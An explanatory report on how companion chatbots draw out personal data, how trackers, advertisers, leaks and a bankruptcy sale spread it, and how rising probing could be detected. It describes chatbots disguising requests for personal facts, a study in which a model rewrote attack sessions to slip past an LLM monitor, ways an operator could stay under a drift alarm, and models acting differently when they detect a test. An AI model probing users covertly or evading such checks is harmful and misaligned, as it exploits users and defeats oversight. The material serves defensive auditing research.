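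Suppose a companion app asks a probing question in one reply out of 20 with a new user, and in one out of five after three months. If each reply is independent of the others, an auditor who sends nine messages on the first day has a 63% chance of seeing no probing question (0.95⁹). At the later rate, the chance would be 13% (0.8⁹). An auditor who tested only on the first day would probably pass the app, and could not discover that its behaviour later changed.

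The auditors also gave the companions little personal information. To protect themselves, Brigham and colleagues signed up as John or Jane Doe and gave a companion a name such as "x" when the app asked for one. Their script did tell the companions that the user was depressed and not feeling well, but in a single short chat the companions couldn't return to the subject days later. In the simulation by Kaneko and colleagues, assistants with memory learned about their users largely by bringing up facts from earlier sessions, which a chatbot can't do in a user's first session. Rauh and colleagues acknowledge that short sessions limited what they could learn about memory and about features that unlock at higher levels, but they point out that a new user's early experience affects everything afterwards.

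Policies and screens can also give a misleading impression of how apps compare. An app with a careless privacy policy might have a character that hardly asks about anything, while one with an exemplary policy might use a system prompt like those in the King's College London trial, whose effects a tester could easily mistake for friendliness in a short test. An auditor who compared only the two apps' documents would wrongly conclude that the second draws out less personal data.

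To establish that a company intended to draw out personal data, an outsider would need the system prompt, the measure used in training and the results of the experiments the company used to choose between designs. Those results would show whether a team kept Replika's diary because users wrote more about themselves after reading it. Evidence that the team looked only at subscriptions would support a more innocent explanation, even though the effect on users might be the same.

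## Where does the accumulated record go?

The woman in Lancaster told one company about her illness, her employer and Marek. How much this could hurt her depends largely on who else gets the record. Parts of it can reach other companies while she is still chatting, and the rest may follow years later if the first company has a security failure or goes bankrupt.

### Trackers on the chat page

Most commercial websites contain trackers, pieces of code from companies such as Google, Meta and TikTok that report what visitors do. On a shop's website, a tracker typically sends the address and title of each page a visitor opens to the company that made the tracker. That company can then show the visitor adverts on other sites for the products they viewed.

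Bekos, Tsouvalas and colleagues (2026), in *Penny for Your Prompts*, explain why the same code reveals more on a chatbot's website. Each conversation has its own page, which the service titles with a summary of what the user asked. A tracker that collects page titles therefore collects these summaries, probably without anyone planning it. From the Lancaster woman's month of conversations, it might collect "Bus times in Lancaster", "Email to hospital manager", "Alcohol with Crohn's medication" and "Birthday present for partner". If it also collected her email address, the tracker's maker would know most of what matters in her record without reading any of her messages.

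In *Prompt like a Butterfly, Sting like a Tracker*, Oliveira, Sanchez and colleagues at IMDEA Networks, a research institute in Madrid, examined nine services: ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini, Copilot, Grok, DeepSeek, Perplexity, Le Chat and Meta AI. Rijo (2026) describes their method in *6 of 9 AI chatbots pass chat titles or links to trackers*. In May 2026, the researchers asked each service questions that someone with a medical condition might ask. They used a browser's developer tools to record what the websites sent out, and a specially prepared phone to record what the eight available Android apps sent out. They compared different cookie choices, guest, free and paid accounts, and shared and unshared conversations.

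Every service contacted at least one advertising or tracking company. This finding depends partly on counting Google's advertising systems as third parties even when the chatbot was Google's own. *Tracking Conversations* (2026), a study of 20 chatbots, put companies that shared an owner with the chatbot in a separate category and found that Gemini and Meta AI contacted no third parties. That may not reassure Meta AI users, since Meta itself makes its money from advertising.

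Six of the nine websites and three of the eight apps also sent out parts of conversations. The main examples come from Cornelißen (2026), in *KI-Chats geben Gesprächsdaten an Tracker weiter*, and Zahn, in *ChatGPT, Claude, Grok*:

| What left the service | Where it came from | Who received it |
|---|---|---|
| Link to the conversation | Five websites, including ChatGPT, Claude and Grok | Nine trackers |
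| Title of the conversation | The Grok, Gemini and Le Chat websites | Nine companies, including Meta and TikTok |
| Text the user typed | Perplexity's Android app | Wingify, a testing service |
| Screenshot and latest message | Grok, when a user shared a conversation | Meta and TikTok, among others |

These items often travelled with something that identified the user, such as a hashed email address. Hashing turns an address into a code that is hard to reverse. But an advertising company that already has the woman's address can compute the same code and match the two, so hashing does little to hide her from that company.

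Rejecting cookies stopped only some of the tracking. Rijo reports that 80.8% of the third-party services stayed active afterwards, and Cornelißen reports that trackers at four of the nine chatbots kept collecting data. Paying for an account made no clear difference. Rejecting cookies did stop Claude from forwarding data to 11 advertising platforms. Some of this forwarding happens between companies' servers, where a browser ad blocker can't stop it.

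Bekos and colleagues found similar leaks in a larger group of 42 chatbot websites, which they tested from the United States in the same month. Twenty-one of the websites leaked conversation titles to trackers, and nine leaked the exact text of users' messages. Of the 13 general-purpose chatbots that leaked either, 11 also gave trackers the user's email address. The 42 included seven health chatbots, to which the researchers described symptoms of anxiety and an interest in medication. They also included Character.AI and PolyBuzz, whose conversation titles contain the character's name. A leaked title from a companion app could therefore reveal that someone has an AI girlfriend, even if none of their messages leaked.

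### Links that anyone can open

A leaked link matters much more if a stranger can open it. LeakyLM, the IMDEA team's first report from May 2026, compared four services. Only the account holder could open a ChatGPT or Claude conversation, unless she had shared it. By default, anyone with the link could open Grok conversations and Perplexity conversations by people who hadn't logged in, so a company that received the link could read the entire conversation.

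The blogger ndurner, in *LeakyLM*, argues that the May report overstated its evidence, because ChatGPT and Claude had leaked titles, links and identifiers but not conversations. The criticism is fair, although a title alone can reveal an illness. The later study is clearer about the differences between services.

The researchers have no evidence that the trackers' makers read anyone's conversations. To test whether anybody was reading Grok's, they planted links in them. According to Cornelißen, the links received 70 visits from 70 internet addresses in 14 countries over the following hours and days. Evidently the links had been extracted from the conversations, but the visits don't show who or what did it. They may have come from automated systems, perhaps those of xAI, the company behind Grok. The researchers told xAI about the problem in April, but Grok's conversations were still open by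 default on 10 September.

All nine services let anyone with a shared link read the conversation without logging in, and the pages that display shared conversations contained trackers from nine companies in total. A user who shares a conversation to show a friend one funny exchange may forget that it also includes an earlier discussion of her medicine.

### Choosing adverts from conversations

A chatbot company can profit from what users tell it without sending their words to anyone. Meta (2025) announced that from 16 December 2025 it would use people's interactions with Meta AI to personalise the posts and adverts they see. For example, iAfrica says someone who discusses hiking might later see adverts for boots, and it reports that people who use Meta AI can't opt out. Meta combines information across its apps only for accounts that a user has added to the same Accounts Center. If a user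 has never added her WhatsApp account, her chats with Meta AI on WhatsApp won't influence her adverts on Instagram.

Meta says it doesn't use conversations about certain sensitive topics, such as health or trade union membership, to show people adverts. That should cover the Lancaster woman's question about alcohol and her medicine. But if she asks for low-fibre recipes without saying why, Meta's software may well classify the conversation as being about food.

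Facebook's privacy policy also covers what other people tell Meta AI about a user, according to *Facebook now uses AI interactions to personalise experiences and ads* (Naidu, 2025). If Marek has a Facebook account, his partner's complaints about him could become part of Meta's information on him.

Information can also flow into the chatbot. In June 2026, Meta announced that it would use people's activity on other companies' websites and apps to personalise Meta AI's replies (Gangwar, 2026, *Meta now wants to use your activity from other websites*). Users can turn off the personalisation, but Meta will still collect the data. A chatbot with access to a user's shopping activity has less need to ask about it. It could also mention a purchase to prompt the user to explain it, much as Scharff got prisoners to talk by appearing to know things already.

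OpenAI started testing adverts in ChatGPT in the United States on 9 February 2026, and had launched them in Britain and four other countries by 11 August, according to OpenAI's *Testing ads in ChatGPT* (2026). Only adults on the free plan and the cheaper paid plan, Go, see them. OpenAI's *Ads in ChatGPT* explains that the system always considers the current conversation when it chooses an advert, and may also consider past chats and memories if the user has left personalisation on. Advertisers receive only totals, such as views and clicks, and OpenAI says it never sells users' data to them.

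OpenAI's *Ad policies* (2026), updated on 20 November, also keep adverts out of conversations about a user's sensitive health condition, grief or loneliness, and those that show unhealthy emotional dependence on ChatGPT. If OpenAI follows these rules, it earns no advertising money directly from many of the conversations in which people confide most, which weakens one motive for encouraging them. But the rules govern where an advert appears, so by themselves they wouldn't stop a stored memory of Crohn's disease from influencing the advert beside a recipe.

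When a user clicks on an advert, the advertiser might also learn roughly what they were discussing. Advertisers can give OpenAI "context hints", which describe conversations where their products may be relevant. Suppose a clothing company describes conversations about returning to work after maternity leave. When someone clicks on its advert, the company can guess why she saw it, even though OpenAI sent it none of her words. The guess would be rough, because the system treats the hints only as guidance, and OpenAI says it will build in protections against narrow targeting.

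There is no public evidence that Meta AI or ChatGPT asks personal questions to choose adverts. Most users reveal a lot about themselves just by asking for help.

### Forty-three million messages on an open server

Companies can also expose a record by accident. In October 2025, the news site Cybernews reported that the maker of two companion apps, Chattee Chat and GiMe Chat, had left a server open to anyone who found its address. The server held more than 43 million messages and over 600,000 images and videos from more than 400,000 users. It also revealed users' IP addresses and codes that identified their devices, but not their names or email addresses.

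These figures work out to an average of about 107 messages per user, though some people had probably written only a few and others thousands. A long series of messages can identify some people even without a name, and a photograph of the user's face could make this much easier.

The leak shows that strangers could have copied the conversations, but not that anyone did. It also shows that users depend on the security of the app's maker. Someone can come to trust a character over months of conversation while learning almost nothing about the company's servers.

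### The sale of Character.AI

A record can also change hands when the company that holds it goes bankrupt. Character Technologies, the company behind Character.AI, filed for bankruptcy on 12 October 2026 under Chapter 11, a US procedure that lets a company keep operating while it deals with its debts. The company said in its *Chapter 11 Update and Transaction Notice* (2026) that it wanted to sell or license all or nearly all of its assets.

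The company's plan soon met resistance over users' conversations. On 27 October, the US Trustee asked for a consumer privacy ombudsman to advise the court on which data the company could sell and on what terms. So did 39 states and Washington, DC. *Character.AI's bankruptcy sale and the handling of user chats* (2026) reports that the company thought its privacy policy already permitted the transfer, even though some of its characters had promised users confidentiality. On 30 October, the judge encouraged the company to consider an ombudsman but didn't require one. The Trustee appointed Lucy Thomson to the role on 18 November, according to court records listed by Jones.

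By then, Smirks and Pangs Acquisition LLC had made an opening bid of $10 million for the app and its user data. The company had existed for one day when Character.AI named it as a bidder on 14 November. Harrison Dupré (2026), in *Bankrupt Chatbot Startup Looking to Sell Troves of Child Data*, reports that Character.AI tried to keep secret who was behind the bid. The judge required disclosure before the bid could open the auction, and the backer was revealed to be Octave Advisors, a New York investment firm.

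Attorneys general from 42 states and territories moved to block the sale. They said the data included chat histories from more than 21 million American accounts, 2.1 million of them belonging to minors. One person can have several accounts, so the number of people may be lower. In a later article, Harrison Dupré writes that the data also includes internet addresses, locations and "risk scores".

Rijo (2026), in *Character.ai's $10m sale hinges on moving chats without further consent*, found that the contract for the opening bid required a court order letting the chats move without anyone's further consent. Character.AI's promises in the contract about user consent and age checks would expire when the sale closed, and the buyer didn't commit to any privacy rules after that.

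Character.AI announced on 2 December that Smirks and Pangs had won the auction. In *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026), the company valued the winning bid at more than $32 million in "cash and other valuable consideration". Cash made up $24.7 million of that, according to The News International's *Character.ai sells app and ongoing business for $24.7M cash in bankruptcy auction* (2026). Disney will pay a separate $20 million, mainly for a licence to some of the company's intellectual property.

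Character.AI said the deal "is not a sale of user data to a data buyer". Smirks and Pangs will keep the service running, and the data will move with it so that people can still reach their characters and old chats. Character.AI also said the buyer will not receive the accounts of users under 18 or any data associated with them.

The first statement is plausible. A company that wanted only the data would have little use for the brand, the apps and the AI models, which Smirks and Pangs is also buying. Deleting everything would also cause some users to lose a companion they have talked to for years. But the statement describes what the buyer intends now. If it can't make the app profitable, as the last owner couldn't, it might look for other ways to earn money from the conversations, or sell them again. Unless the final contract or the court adds restrictions that the November contract lacked,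 users would have to rely on the privacy policy and the law.

Excluding minors is a real concession, but it can work only for users the company knows are under 18. If a 15-year-old signed up as an adult and the age checks didn't catch it, the buyer will presumably get those conversations. Minors' conversations may also have influenced the AI models, which are part of the sale. In an objection filed on 20 November, the states asked the judge to exclude certain kinds of sensitive data and the models trained on them. Jones points out that deleting a chat doesn't remove what a model has already learned from it.

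The sale still needs the court's approval. As of 5 December, the hearing was due on 7 and 8 December, and Character.AI expected to complete the sale around the end of the month.

The $24.7 million price works out to about $1.18 for each of the 21 million American accounts. The conversations must have sold for less, because the price also covered everything else in the sale. It took just over seven weeks from the bankruptcy filing to find a new owner for them, and they may include hundreds of hours of one person confiding in a character.

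### What has happened to people so far

Exposure is the best-documented harm. Besides the open server and Grok's public links, Cornelißen mentions that shared Claude conversations turned up in Google's search results in July 2026. It is much harder to find out what people did with the exposed conversations, because a victim may not know that her employer or a former partner has seen them, and one who does has good reasons not to publicise it.

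The clearest case of extortion involved therapists' notes rather than chatbot conversations. In 2020, a blackmailer with records stolen from Vastaamo, a Finnish chain of psychotherapy clinics, threatened to publish thousands of patients' notes unless they paid. He had already published some. A companion app's record could be at least as useful to a blackmailer, since it contains the user's own words and sometimes their photographs. Vastaamo's therapists were also licensed professionals with a legal duty of confidentiality, which a chatbot doesn't have.

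Fraud based on leaked companion chats is still mostly a fear, though a reasonable one. A stolen record could immediately give a scammer most of the information that the scam workers interviewed by Gressel and colleagues had to get by asking their targets. It could also reveal what makes the person lonely or worried.

There is even less evidence about what advertising companies do with the titles and links they receive. They could add "Alcohol with Crohn's medication" to a profile that already contains the woman's purchases, or discard it unread. Neither she nor the researchers who recorded the traffic can see what happens to the data after it arrives.

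## How could a rise in probing be detected across sessions?

People reveal more over time even in harmless relationships. The caregivers who talked to the robot Pepper, for example, disclosed more and more over five weeks. So even if someone could read every conversation between the woman in Lancaster and her chatbot, a steady increase in what she revealed would not be a reliable warning sign. An alarm based on disclosure would also go off for many people who had simply become comfortable.

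Counting a user's disclosures would not reliably detect a rise in probing. A user who has become wary may answer fewer questions even as the chatbot asks more, so her disclosures would fall despite the increased probing. A user whose father has just died may tell the chatbot ten painful things in one evening without being asked about any of them.

The chatbot's requests for personal information are a better signal than what the user chooses to volunteer, because the operator influences those requests through the system prompt and training. A rise in unnecessary requests therefore needs an explanation even if the user refuses every one.

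The total number of requests for personal information is a poor signal because it can rise for good reasons. Someone who asked about bus times in March may want help with a disability benefit claim in May, and the chatbot can't help without asking about her health and income. A fair check has to judge the requests in each session against what the user wanted that day.

### Scoring a session

The check starts by reducing each session to one number. A scorer, who could be a person or a language model, lists every request for a personal fact. Each request gets a weight *w* for how sensitive the fact is, and a mark *r* between 0 and 1 for how relevant it is to the user's purpose. The session's score is

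*x* = Σ *w*ᵢ(1 − *r*ᵢ)

A fully relevant request adds nothing, however sensitive it is, and a completely irrelevant one adds its full weight.

Suppose the woman asks for a cheap dinner that won't aggravate her Crohn's disease. With invented weights from 1 to 3, the scoring might look like this:

| What the chatbot does | Sensitivity | Relevance | Points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asks which foods make her ill | 3 | 1 | 0 |
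| Asks how many people are eating | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Remarks that money must be tight on a nurse's salary | 2 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Asks where Marek works | 1 | 0 | 1 |

The session scores 2. The most sensitive question adds nothing to the score because the chatbot needs the answer to suggest a safe meal. The remark about her salary counts as a request because it invites a correction.

A simple test of a question's relevance is whether a different answer would change the help the user gets. Whether onions make her ill should affect the recipe, but where Marek works should not.

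Almost any question could be relevant in a companion app, so it may help to compare the chatbot with a model that lacks the operator's instructions. Xu and colleagues made a similar comparison in HUSH-Bench, the test of uninvited reminders, where they compared each reply with the same model's reply to the same message without any memory. Here, a scorer could give the conversation so far to the model without instructions and count how often it asked for the same fact. If that model asked about Marek's job in one reply out of 50 and the companion asked in one out of five, the topic alone probably wouldn't explain the difference.

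For each test case, HUSH-Bench also has a written note on what a good answer may use, what would go too far, and which ordinary personal touches are acceptable. Its judge doesn't see the name of the model or the type of memory. Both precautions would also be useful in a check for drift. A scorer who knew that a transcript came from the third month of a relationship might expect more probing and so find it.

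The scorer should also list what the user disclosed, without counting these disclosures toward the score. The list shows which requests succeeded and who raised each subject first. A follow-up question about an illness the user has just mentioned is less suspicious than a question that introduces the subject.

There is no perfect way to set the weights or account for session length. Fixed weights are crude because even an employer's name can identify someone once the record contains enough other facts. Longer sessions leave room for more requests, so a user who chats for longer each week could appear to be facing more probing. Dividing the score by the number of replies would correct for this, but a few intrusive questions among a lot of small talk would then barely raise the score.

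### How well can software do the scoring?

Finding disclosures is the easiest part. To count them in their trial at King's College London, Zhan and colleagues first compared two programs with a human coder, one of the paper's co-authors, on 60 conversations containing 1,612 turns. They measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which allows for agreement by chance:

κ = (*p*ₒ − *p*ₑ) / (1 − *p*ₑ)

Here *p*ₒ is how often the program and the person agreed, and *p*ₑ is how often they would have agreed by chance. NuExtract, a language model specialised in extracting facts from text, scored 0.818, while Presidio, an older Microsoft tool, scored only 0.32. If chance agreement were 45%, these scores would correspond to actual agreement of about 90% and 63%.

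Zhan and colleagues considered NuExtract good enough for comparing chatbots, which doesn't require an exact count. Measuring drift doesn't require one either, since a program that always misses a tenth of the disclosures would still show whether they were increasing. But the errors could matter if they depended on the subject. If NuExtract missed a larger share of health facts than of names, it would understate the change as a conversation moved from introductions to illness.

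The King's College London researchers coded the chatbot's requests by reading the conversations, so these figures don't show how well software finds them. One researcher coded all the conversations and another checked 60, and their agreement on the coding as a whole had a kappa of 0.84. So people can apply such a scheme fairly consistently, at least when many of the requests are as blunt as the direct chatbot's.

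Research on social engineering (manipulating people into giving up information or access) comes closer to automating this step. For *Defending Against Social Engineering Attacks in the Age of LLMs*, Ai, Kumarage and colleagues (2024) used GPT-4 to generate 1,400 conversations in which a stranger contacts someone on LinkedIn, posing as an academic collaborator, funder, journalist or recruiter. The stranger wants sensitive information for a bad purpose in some conversations and makes only reasonable requests, if any, in others.

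Their detector, ConvoSentinel, works in three stages:

1. A small language model checks each of the stranger's messages for a request for sensitive information.
2. If it finds one, a second model reads that message with the few before it, compares them with similar labelled examples, and judges whether the intent is malicious.
3. A third model reads the whole conversation along with these findings and gives a verdict.

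The researchers measured accuracy with the F1 score, which is 1 for a perfect detector and falls with missed cases and false alarms. In the first stage, a small model trained for the task scored 0.89, while GPT-4 without examples scored 0.78. Judging intent was harder, and the complete system scored 0.80 on 360 test conversations, barely better than the 0.78 that GPT-4 achieved with just two examples. After only five messages, the system scored 0.74.

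People also found intent hard to judge. Three annotators read each of 400 conversations, and their agreement was 0.63 on a scale like Cohen's kappa. In 14% of the conversations, at least one annotator found the stranger's intent very ambiguous. Software can't be much more reliable than the human judgments used to test it. Relevance would probably be hard to score too, since it also depends on why someone is asking.

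*Personalized Attacks of Social Engineering in Multi-turn Conversations* (Kumarage, Johnson and colleagues, 2025) made the task harder by simulating victims with different personalities. Its dataset contains 900 malicious and 450 harmless conversations of ten rounds each. ConvoSentinel's F1 score was only 0.64 on this data. The paper's own detector, which also considers the victim's personality and the attacker's tactics, scored 0.815 and was right 81.3% of the time. But it received the victim's personality in advance, so it would probably do worse with someone whose personality it didn't know.

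The detectors recognised failed attacks comparatively easily, because the attacker kept asking openly for the same information. They had more trouble when the attacker built trust without yet obtaining anything sensitive. Kumarage and colleagues conclude that existing detectors rely too much on sensitive information being disclosed. This matters for gradual elicitation because a relationship that lasts months may include many sessions without such a disclosure.

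Disguised requests make a rise in probing even harder to detect. The chatbot that Zhang and colleagues built at Tsinghua University had rules against repeatedly asking for sensitive information outright. In one of their examples, a chatbot recommending restaurants assumes that a special occasion calls for fine dining, and the user replies that her budget is modest. A language model could recognise the assumption as a request, but one example is seldom enough to distinguish it from an honest misunderstanding.

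### Why not give a model the whole history?

A language model can now read months of conversation at once and be asked, without any scores, whether the chatbot has been probing. The best recent evidence suggests that this works less well than one might hope. *Cross-Session Threats in AI Agents* (Azarafrooz, 2026) describes a test with 26 simulated attacks on companies' AI systems, most of them spread over 20 to 40 sessions, and 28 harmless histories, half of them written to look suspicious. Claude Sonnet 4.6 looked for the attacks in three ways.

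| What the model read | Attacks found | Attacks found after disguise | False alarms, ordinary histories | False alarms, suspicious-looking histories |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each session separately | 26 of 26 | 14 of 26 | 3 of 14 | 9 of 14 |
| The whole history | 23 of 26 | 13 of 26 | 0 of 14 | 7 of 14 |
| Up to 50 selected fragments | 25 of 26 | 19 of 26 | 0 of 14 | 3 of 14 |

Another model disguised the attacks by rewriting each session that had looked suspicious on its own, mostly by making the requests sound like authorised work. It had up to six attempts to get each session past the detector. The rewrites were meant to fool only the detector that read sessions separately, but they also fooled the one that read all the sessions.

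Azarafrooz attributes the missed attacks to dilution, meaning that a few telling sessions get lost among many ordinary ones. The histories fitted easily within the model's input limit, so no text was cut off. In six of the disguised attacks, at least one session still looked suspicious by itself, but the model that read the whole history missed the attack. A separate program that selected the most surprising fragments reduced this problem.

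These attacks targeted AI agents, not people confiding in a chatbot. One of them resembles gradual elicitation because it consists of harmless questions whose answers together reveal something sensitive about an organisation. The model that read the whole history missed this attack both before and after it was disguised, while the model that read selected fragments found it both times. This is only one case, from a small experiment whose detectors all came from a single model family.

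The disguise suggests that any check on probing could be evaded. A dishonest operator could run a similar detector before releasing a chatbot and reword the chatbot's questions until they seemed relevant. The Tsinghua chatbot already did something close to this with its own replies.

### Adding up small increases

Scoring each session separately and then looking for a trend avoids some of the dilution, because a session with little probing doesn't lower the score of one with more. But a limit on each session's score wouldn't be enough, since a chatbot could always stay just below it. The cumulative sum test, which the statistician E. S. Page published in 1954, detects small increases that persist.

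The test keeps a running total *S*, which starts at zero. After session *t*, with score *x*ₜ, the new total is

*S*ₜ = max(0, *S*ₜ₋₁ + *x*ₜ − *k*)

The total rises when a session's probing score is above the allowance, *k*, and falls when the score is below it, but never goes below zero. The test raises an alarm when the total exceeds a threshold, *h*.

Suppose a chatbot's scores over seven sessions are 1, 1, 2, 2, 3, 3 and 3, with *k* = 1.5 and *h* = 4:

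| Session | Score | Score minus 1.5 | Running total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | −0.5 | 0 |
| 2 | 1 | −0.5 | 0 |
| 3 | 2 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 4 | 2 | 0.5 | 1.0 |
| 5 | 3 | 1.5 | 2.5 |
| 6 | 3 | 1.5 | 4.0 |
| 7 | 3 | 1.5 | 5.5 |

The total reaches 4 in session six, but the alarm goes off only when the total exceeds 4, in session seven. A limit of 5 points per session would have missed this chatbot, because its highest score in any session was 3.

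A single odd session usually isn't enough to trigger an alarm. If the scores were 1, 1, 5, 1, 1, the total would jump to 3.5 and then fall to 3 and 2.5 without triggering one. For this reason, *Detecting Fluent Optimization-Based Adversarial Prompts via Sequential Entropy Changes* (2026) uses the test to find malicious text in prompts. The paper also describes how to estimate when the change began from the last time the total was zero. In the example that was session two, so the probing probably began to rise in session three.

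Resetting the total at zero stops a long run of low scores from hiding a later rise. Without the reset, 100 sessions with a score of 1 would leave the total at −50. If the score then rose to 3, the total would take 34 sessions to get back above zero. *Sequential Change Point Detection for PSK Modulation Switching* (2026), a paper about radio signals, gives the same reason for the reset. It also sets the allowance halfway between the averages expected before and after the change, which would be 1.5 for detecting a rise from 1 to 2.

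The halfway point has a mathematical justification. The test was designed to add up evidence, measured as the logarithm of how much more likely each score is after a change than before it. If scores follow a bell curve with variance σ² and their average rises from μ₀ to μ₁, the evidence from one score is

((μ₁ − μ₀) / σ²) × (*x* − (μ₀ + μ₁) / 2)

This is positive when the score is above the halfway point and negative when it is below, so subtracting *k* gives the same result apart from a constant factor.

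A higher threshold reduces false alarms but slows detection, as *Unveiling the Entropy Dynamics of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) explains. Suppose an honest chatbot's scores are independent and follow a bell curve with an average of 1 and a standard deviation of 1. With a threshold of 4, a standard approximation gives about one false alarm every 340 sessions. If the average rose to 2, the test would take about eight sessions to detect the change. Raising the threshold to 5 would reduce false alarms to about one every 940 sessions but delay detection by two sessions.

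At a rate of one false alarm in 340 sessions, someone who uses the chatbot every day has about a two in three chance of at least one within a year. Real scores would probably cause more false alarms, because they can't fall below zero and would sometimes be very high.

The test can also miss steady probing, which an operator could exploit. A chatbot that scores 1.4 in every session never raises the total above zero, even though its scores add up to 140 over 100 sessions. A test for drift therefore needs a second check on the overall level of probing. If a chatbot has probed heavily since the first day, its early sessions are a poor baseline, so the allowance should come from ordinary chatbots.

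### Has anyone tried this on chatbot logs?

Nobody seems to have published a test of this method on a chatbot's requests for personal information over many sessions. Yan, Lin and colleagues (2026) did something fairly close in *SafeDream*, using a cumulative sum to detect users who were gradually talking a model into a harmful answer, with false alarms in 7% to 8% of harmless conversations. However, they monitored the user rather than the chatbot, and only within one conversation.

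*The Silent Cost of Conversation History in LLM Reasoning* (Şenol, 2026) found less encouraging results when it tested whether the cumulative sum and four other methods could detect early that a model was losing track of a task in 100-turn conversations. The models' accuracy fell from about 60% to about 10% within 20 turns, but signals such as the consistency of their answers gave no reliable warning across models. When false alarms were kept under control, a single conversation was too short to reveal any but very large drops.

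Probing might give a clearer signal than the quality of answers, which Şenol measured. But 100 sessions is more than three months of daily use, so one user's history may often be too short to reveal a modest rise in probing. The calculated delay of eight sessions before an alarm should therefore count as a best case.

Suitable logs are hard to get. Zhan and colleagues decided not to publish the conversations from their trial, even though participants had agreed to it, because they couldn't reliably remove identifying details. Logs from months of confiding would be even harder to anonymise. Researchers could instead instruct a chatbot to probe simulated users more each week, which would at least show whether the scoring and the test can together detect a rise. It wouldn't show how often the test would raise false alarms with real users.

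### Most alarms would be false

Even an accurate test for malicious chatbots produces mostly false alarms if malicious chatbots are rare. Suppose one chatbot in 1,000 is malicious, and a test detects 95% of malicious chatbots and wrongly flags 1% of honest ones. Out of 100,000 chatbots, 100 are malicious, and the test flags 95 of them. It also flags 999 of the 99,900 honest ones. Only 95 of the 1,094 alarms, about 9%, are correct.

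Catching more malicious chatbots would hardly help. Even if the test caught all of them, only about 9% of alarms would be correct. Reducing the false alarm rate from 1% to 0.1% would raise that share to 49%.

Xu, Zafar and colleagues (2026) report error rates for a related task in *Beyond Detection*. They had five language models follow 240 simulated rental scams and 60 legitimate rental conversations. At each stage, the model could let the conversation continue, advise the renter to check something, warn the renter or stop the conversation. Claude Sonnet 4.6 intervened in 231 of the scams (96.3%) and one of the legitimate conversations (1.7%). GPT-4o intervened in 55.4% of the scams and 20% of the legitimate conversations.

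Claude's record looks nearly perfect because four-fifths of the conversations were scams. If only one in 1,000 had been a scam, about 5% of Claude's interventions would have been correct at the same error rates, and about 0.3% of GPT-4o's. Because the test included only 60 legitimate conversations, Claude's true rate of false alarms could be several times higher or lower than the measured rate.

How much false alarms matter depends on what an alarm triggers. An automatic ban would be indefensible if nine out of ten banned chatbots were benign. But if each alarm only led an investigator to read the chatbot's system prompt, checking 1,094 chatbots to find 95 malicious ones might be worthwhile. Warning users that their companion may be manipulating them would fall between the two, because a false warning could damage a relationship they value.

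Averaging scores across many users would reduce false alarms. If individual scores have a standard deviation of 1, the average of 100 independent scores has a standard deviation of 0.1, which makes a rise from 1 to 2 easy to detect. The scores should come from the same point in each relationship, such as every user's thirtieth session. Otherwise, a software update that reached everyone on the same day could look like probing that grows with trust, and an influx of new users could hide a real rise.

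Averaging scores across users works if the operator treats everyone in roughly the same way. It would miss an attacker who had planted instructions in one person's chatbot, because that person's scores would barely change the average. An operator could also avoid detection by probing only a few users, such as those who seem lonely or rich.

### Who could run the check?

A provider, the user's own device or an outside auditor could each run such a check, but they would have access to different evidence.

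| Who runs it | What they can examine | What they can't examine | Privacy cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| The company that hosts the chatbot | Everyone's sessions and, usually, the system prompt | The user's conversations on other services | Software or staff read everyone's conversations |
| The user's device | One person's sessions with every chatbot she uses | System prompts and other people's sessions | Small if the text stays on the device |
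| An outside auditor with simulated users | Every message in its own tests | Real conversations and, usually, the system prompt | None for real users |

The hosting company has the best evidence because it can average scores across users and investigate an alarm by reading the system prompt. The prompt would reveal an operator's instruction to extract personal information, but not a tendency that came from training. Zhan and colleagues say that platforms such as OpenAI's store should audit the chatbots that outsiders publish there, but they cite research suggesting that OpenAI has struggled to enforce its privacy rules in the store.

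The hosting company is also the least likely to report a problem it caused. A platform may be glad to find a fraudster among its outside developers, but a company whose companion app makes money when users confide in it has little reason to look for probing by its own characters and even less to publish what it finds.

A program on the user's phone or computer wouldn't have this conflict of interest. It could also detect when two chatbots were asking about the same thing. Zhan and colleagues ran NuExtract on their university's own computers, so that kind of scoring doesn't require sending conversations to another company. But a phone is much less powerful than those computers, and a smaller model may judge relevance badly.

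The cumulative sum test is suited to running on a user's device because it needs very little data. After scoring a session, the program can delete the text and keep only the running total. Keeping the questions that raised the score would also be useful, because the user could then see what caused an alarm and decide whether those questions bothered her. Willing users could also send their scores, but not their conversations, to a researcher who would average them.

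A device can usually follow only one person, so it would raise many false alarms or take a long time to detect a rise in probing. The user would also have to install it, and the people most at risk from gradual elicitation are less likely to do so because they trust their chatbots.

An outside auditor could use simulated users instead of reading real conversations. Each would have an invented home, job, family and medical history. A language model would play each user through dozens of sessions, asking for ordinary help and answering the chatbot's questions. Unlike the brief audits of companion apps, this could detect whether the chatbot probes more in later sessions.

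Auditors could start with the simulated victims that Kumarage and colleagues built, which had different levels of traits such as agreeableness and conscientiousness. The attackers' success varied with these traits. Highly agreeable victims often gave attackers what they wanted, while less agreeable ones resisted at first but sometimes came to trust them. An auditor who created only trusting users might never discover how a chatbot behaves after a user refuses.

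A fairly small audit could detect a large rise in probing. If scores vary independently with a standard deviation of 1, an auditor with 32 simulated users could measure the average difference between their first and sixtieth sessions with a standard error of 0.25. A rise of one point would be four times the standard error, and so unlikely to be due to chance. The auditor could also repeat the test on an ordinary chatbot with the same simulated users, to measure how much requests for personal information increase when nobody is trying to extract it.

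The main drawback of this kind of audit might be the time it takes. If an app uses the date or unlocks features after a certain number of days, 60 daily sessions will take about two months, and the company may change the model during that time. Simulated users may also behave differently from real people. Kumarage and colleagues warn that language models invent things and tend to be agreeable, and a chatbot might respond to an unnaturally cooperative user by asking more questions. A model that detects a test may also ask fewer questions than it would ask a real user, which weakens any audit of this kind.

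### The privacy cost of reading every session

A company that checks every conversation for requests for sensitive information has to process the most private parts of its users' lives. A careless check would produce a list of each user's illnesses, debts and fears, labelled by sensitivity, which would be more useful to a thief than the original transcripts. Users could also object on grounds of contextual integrity, because someone who described her symptoms to get advice didn't share them with a safety team.

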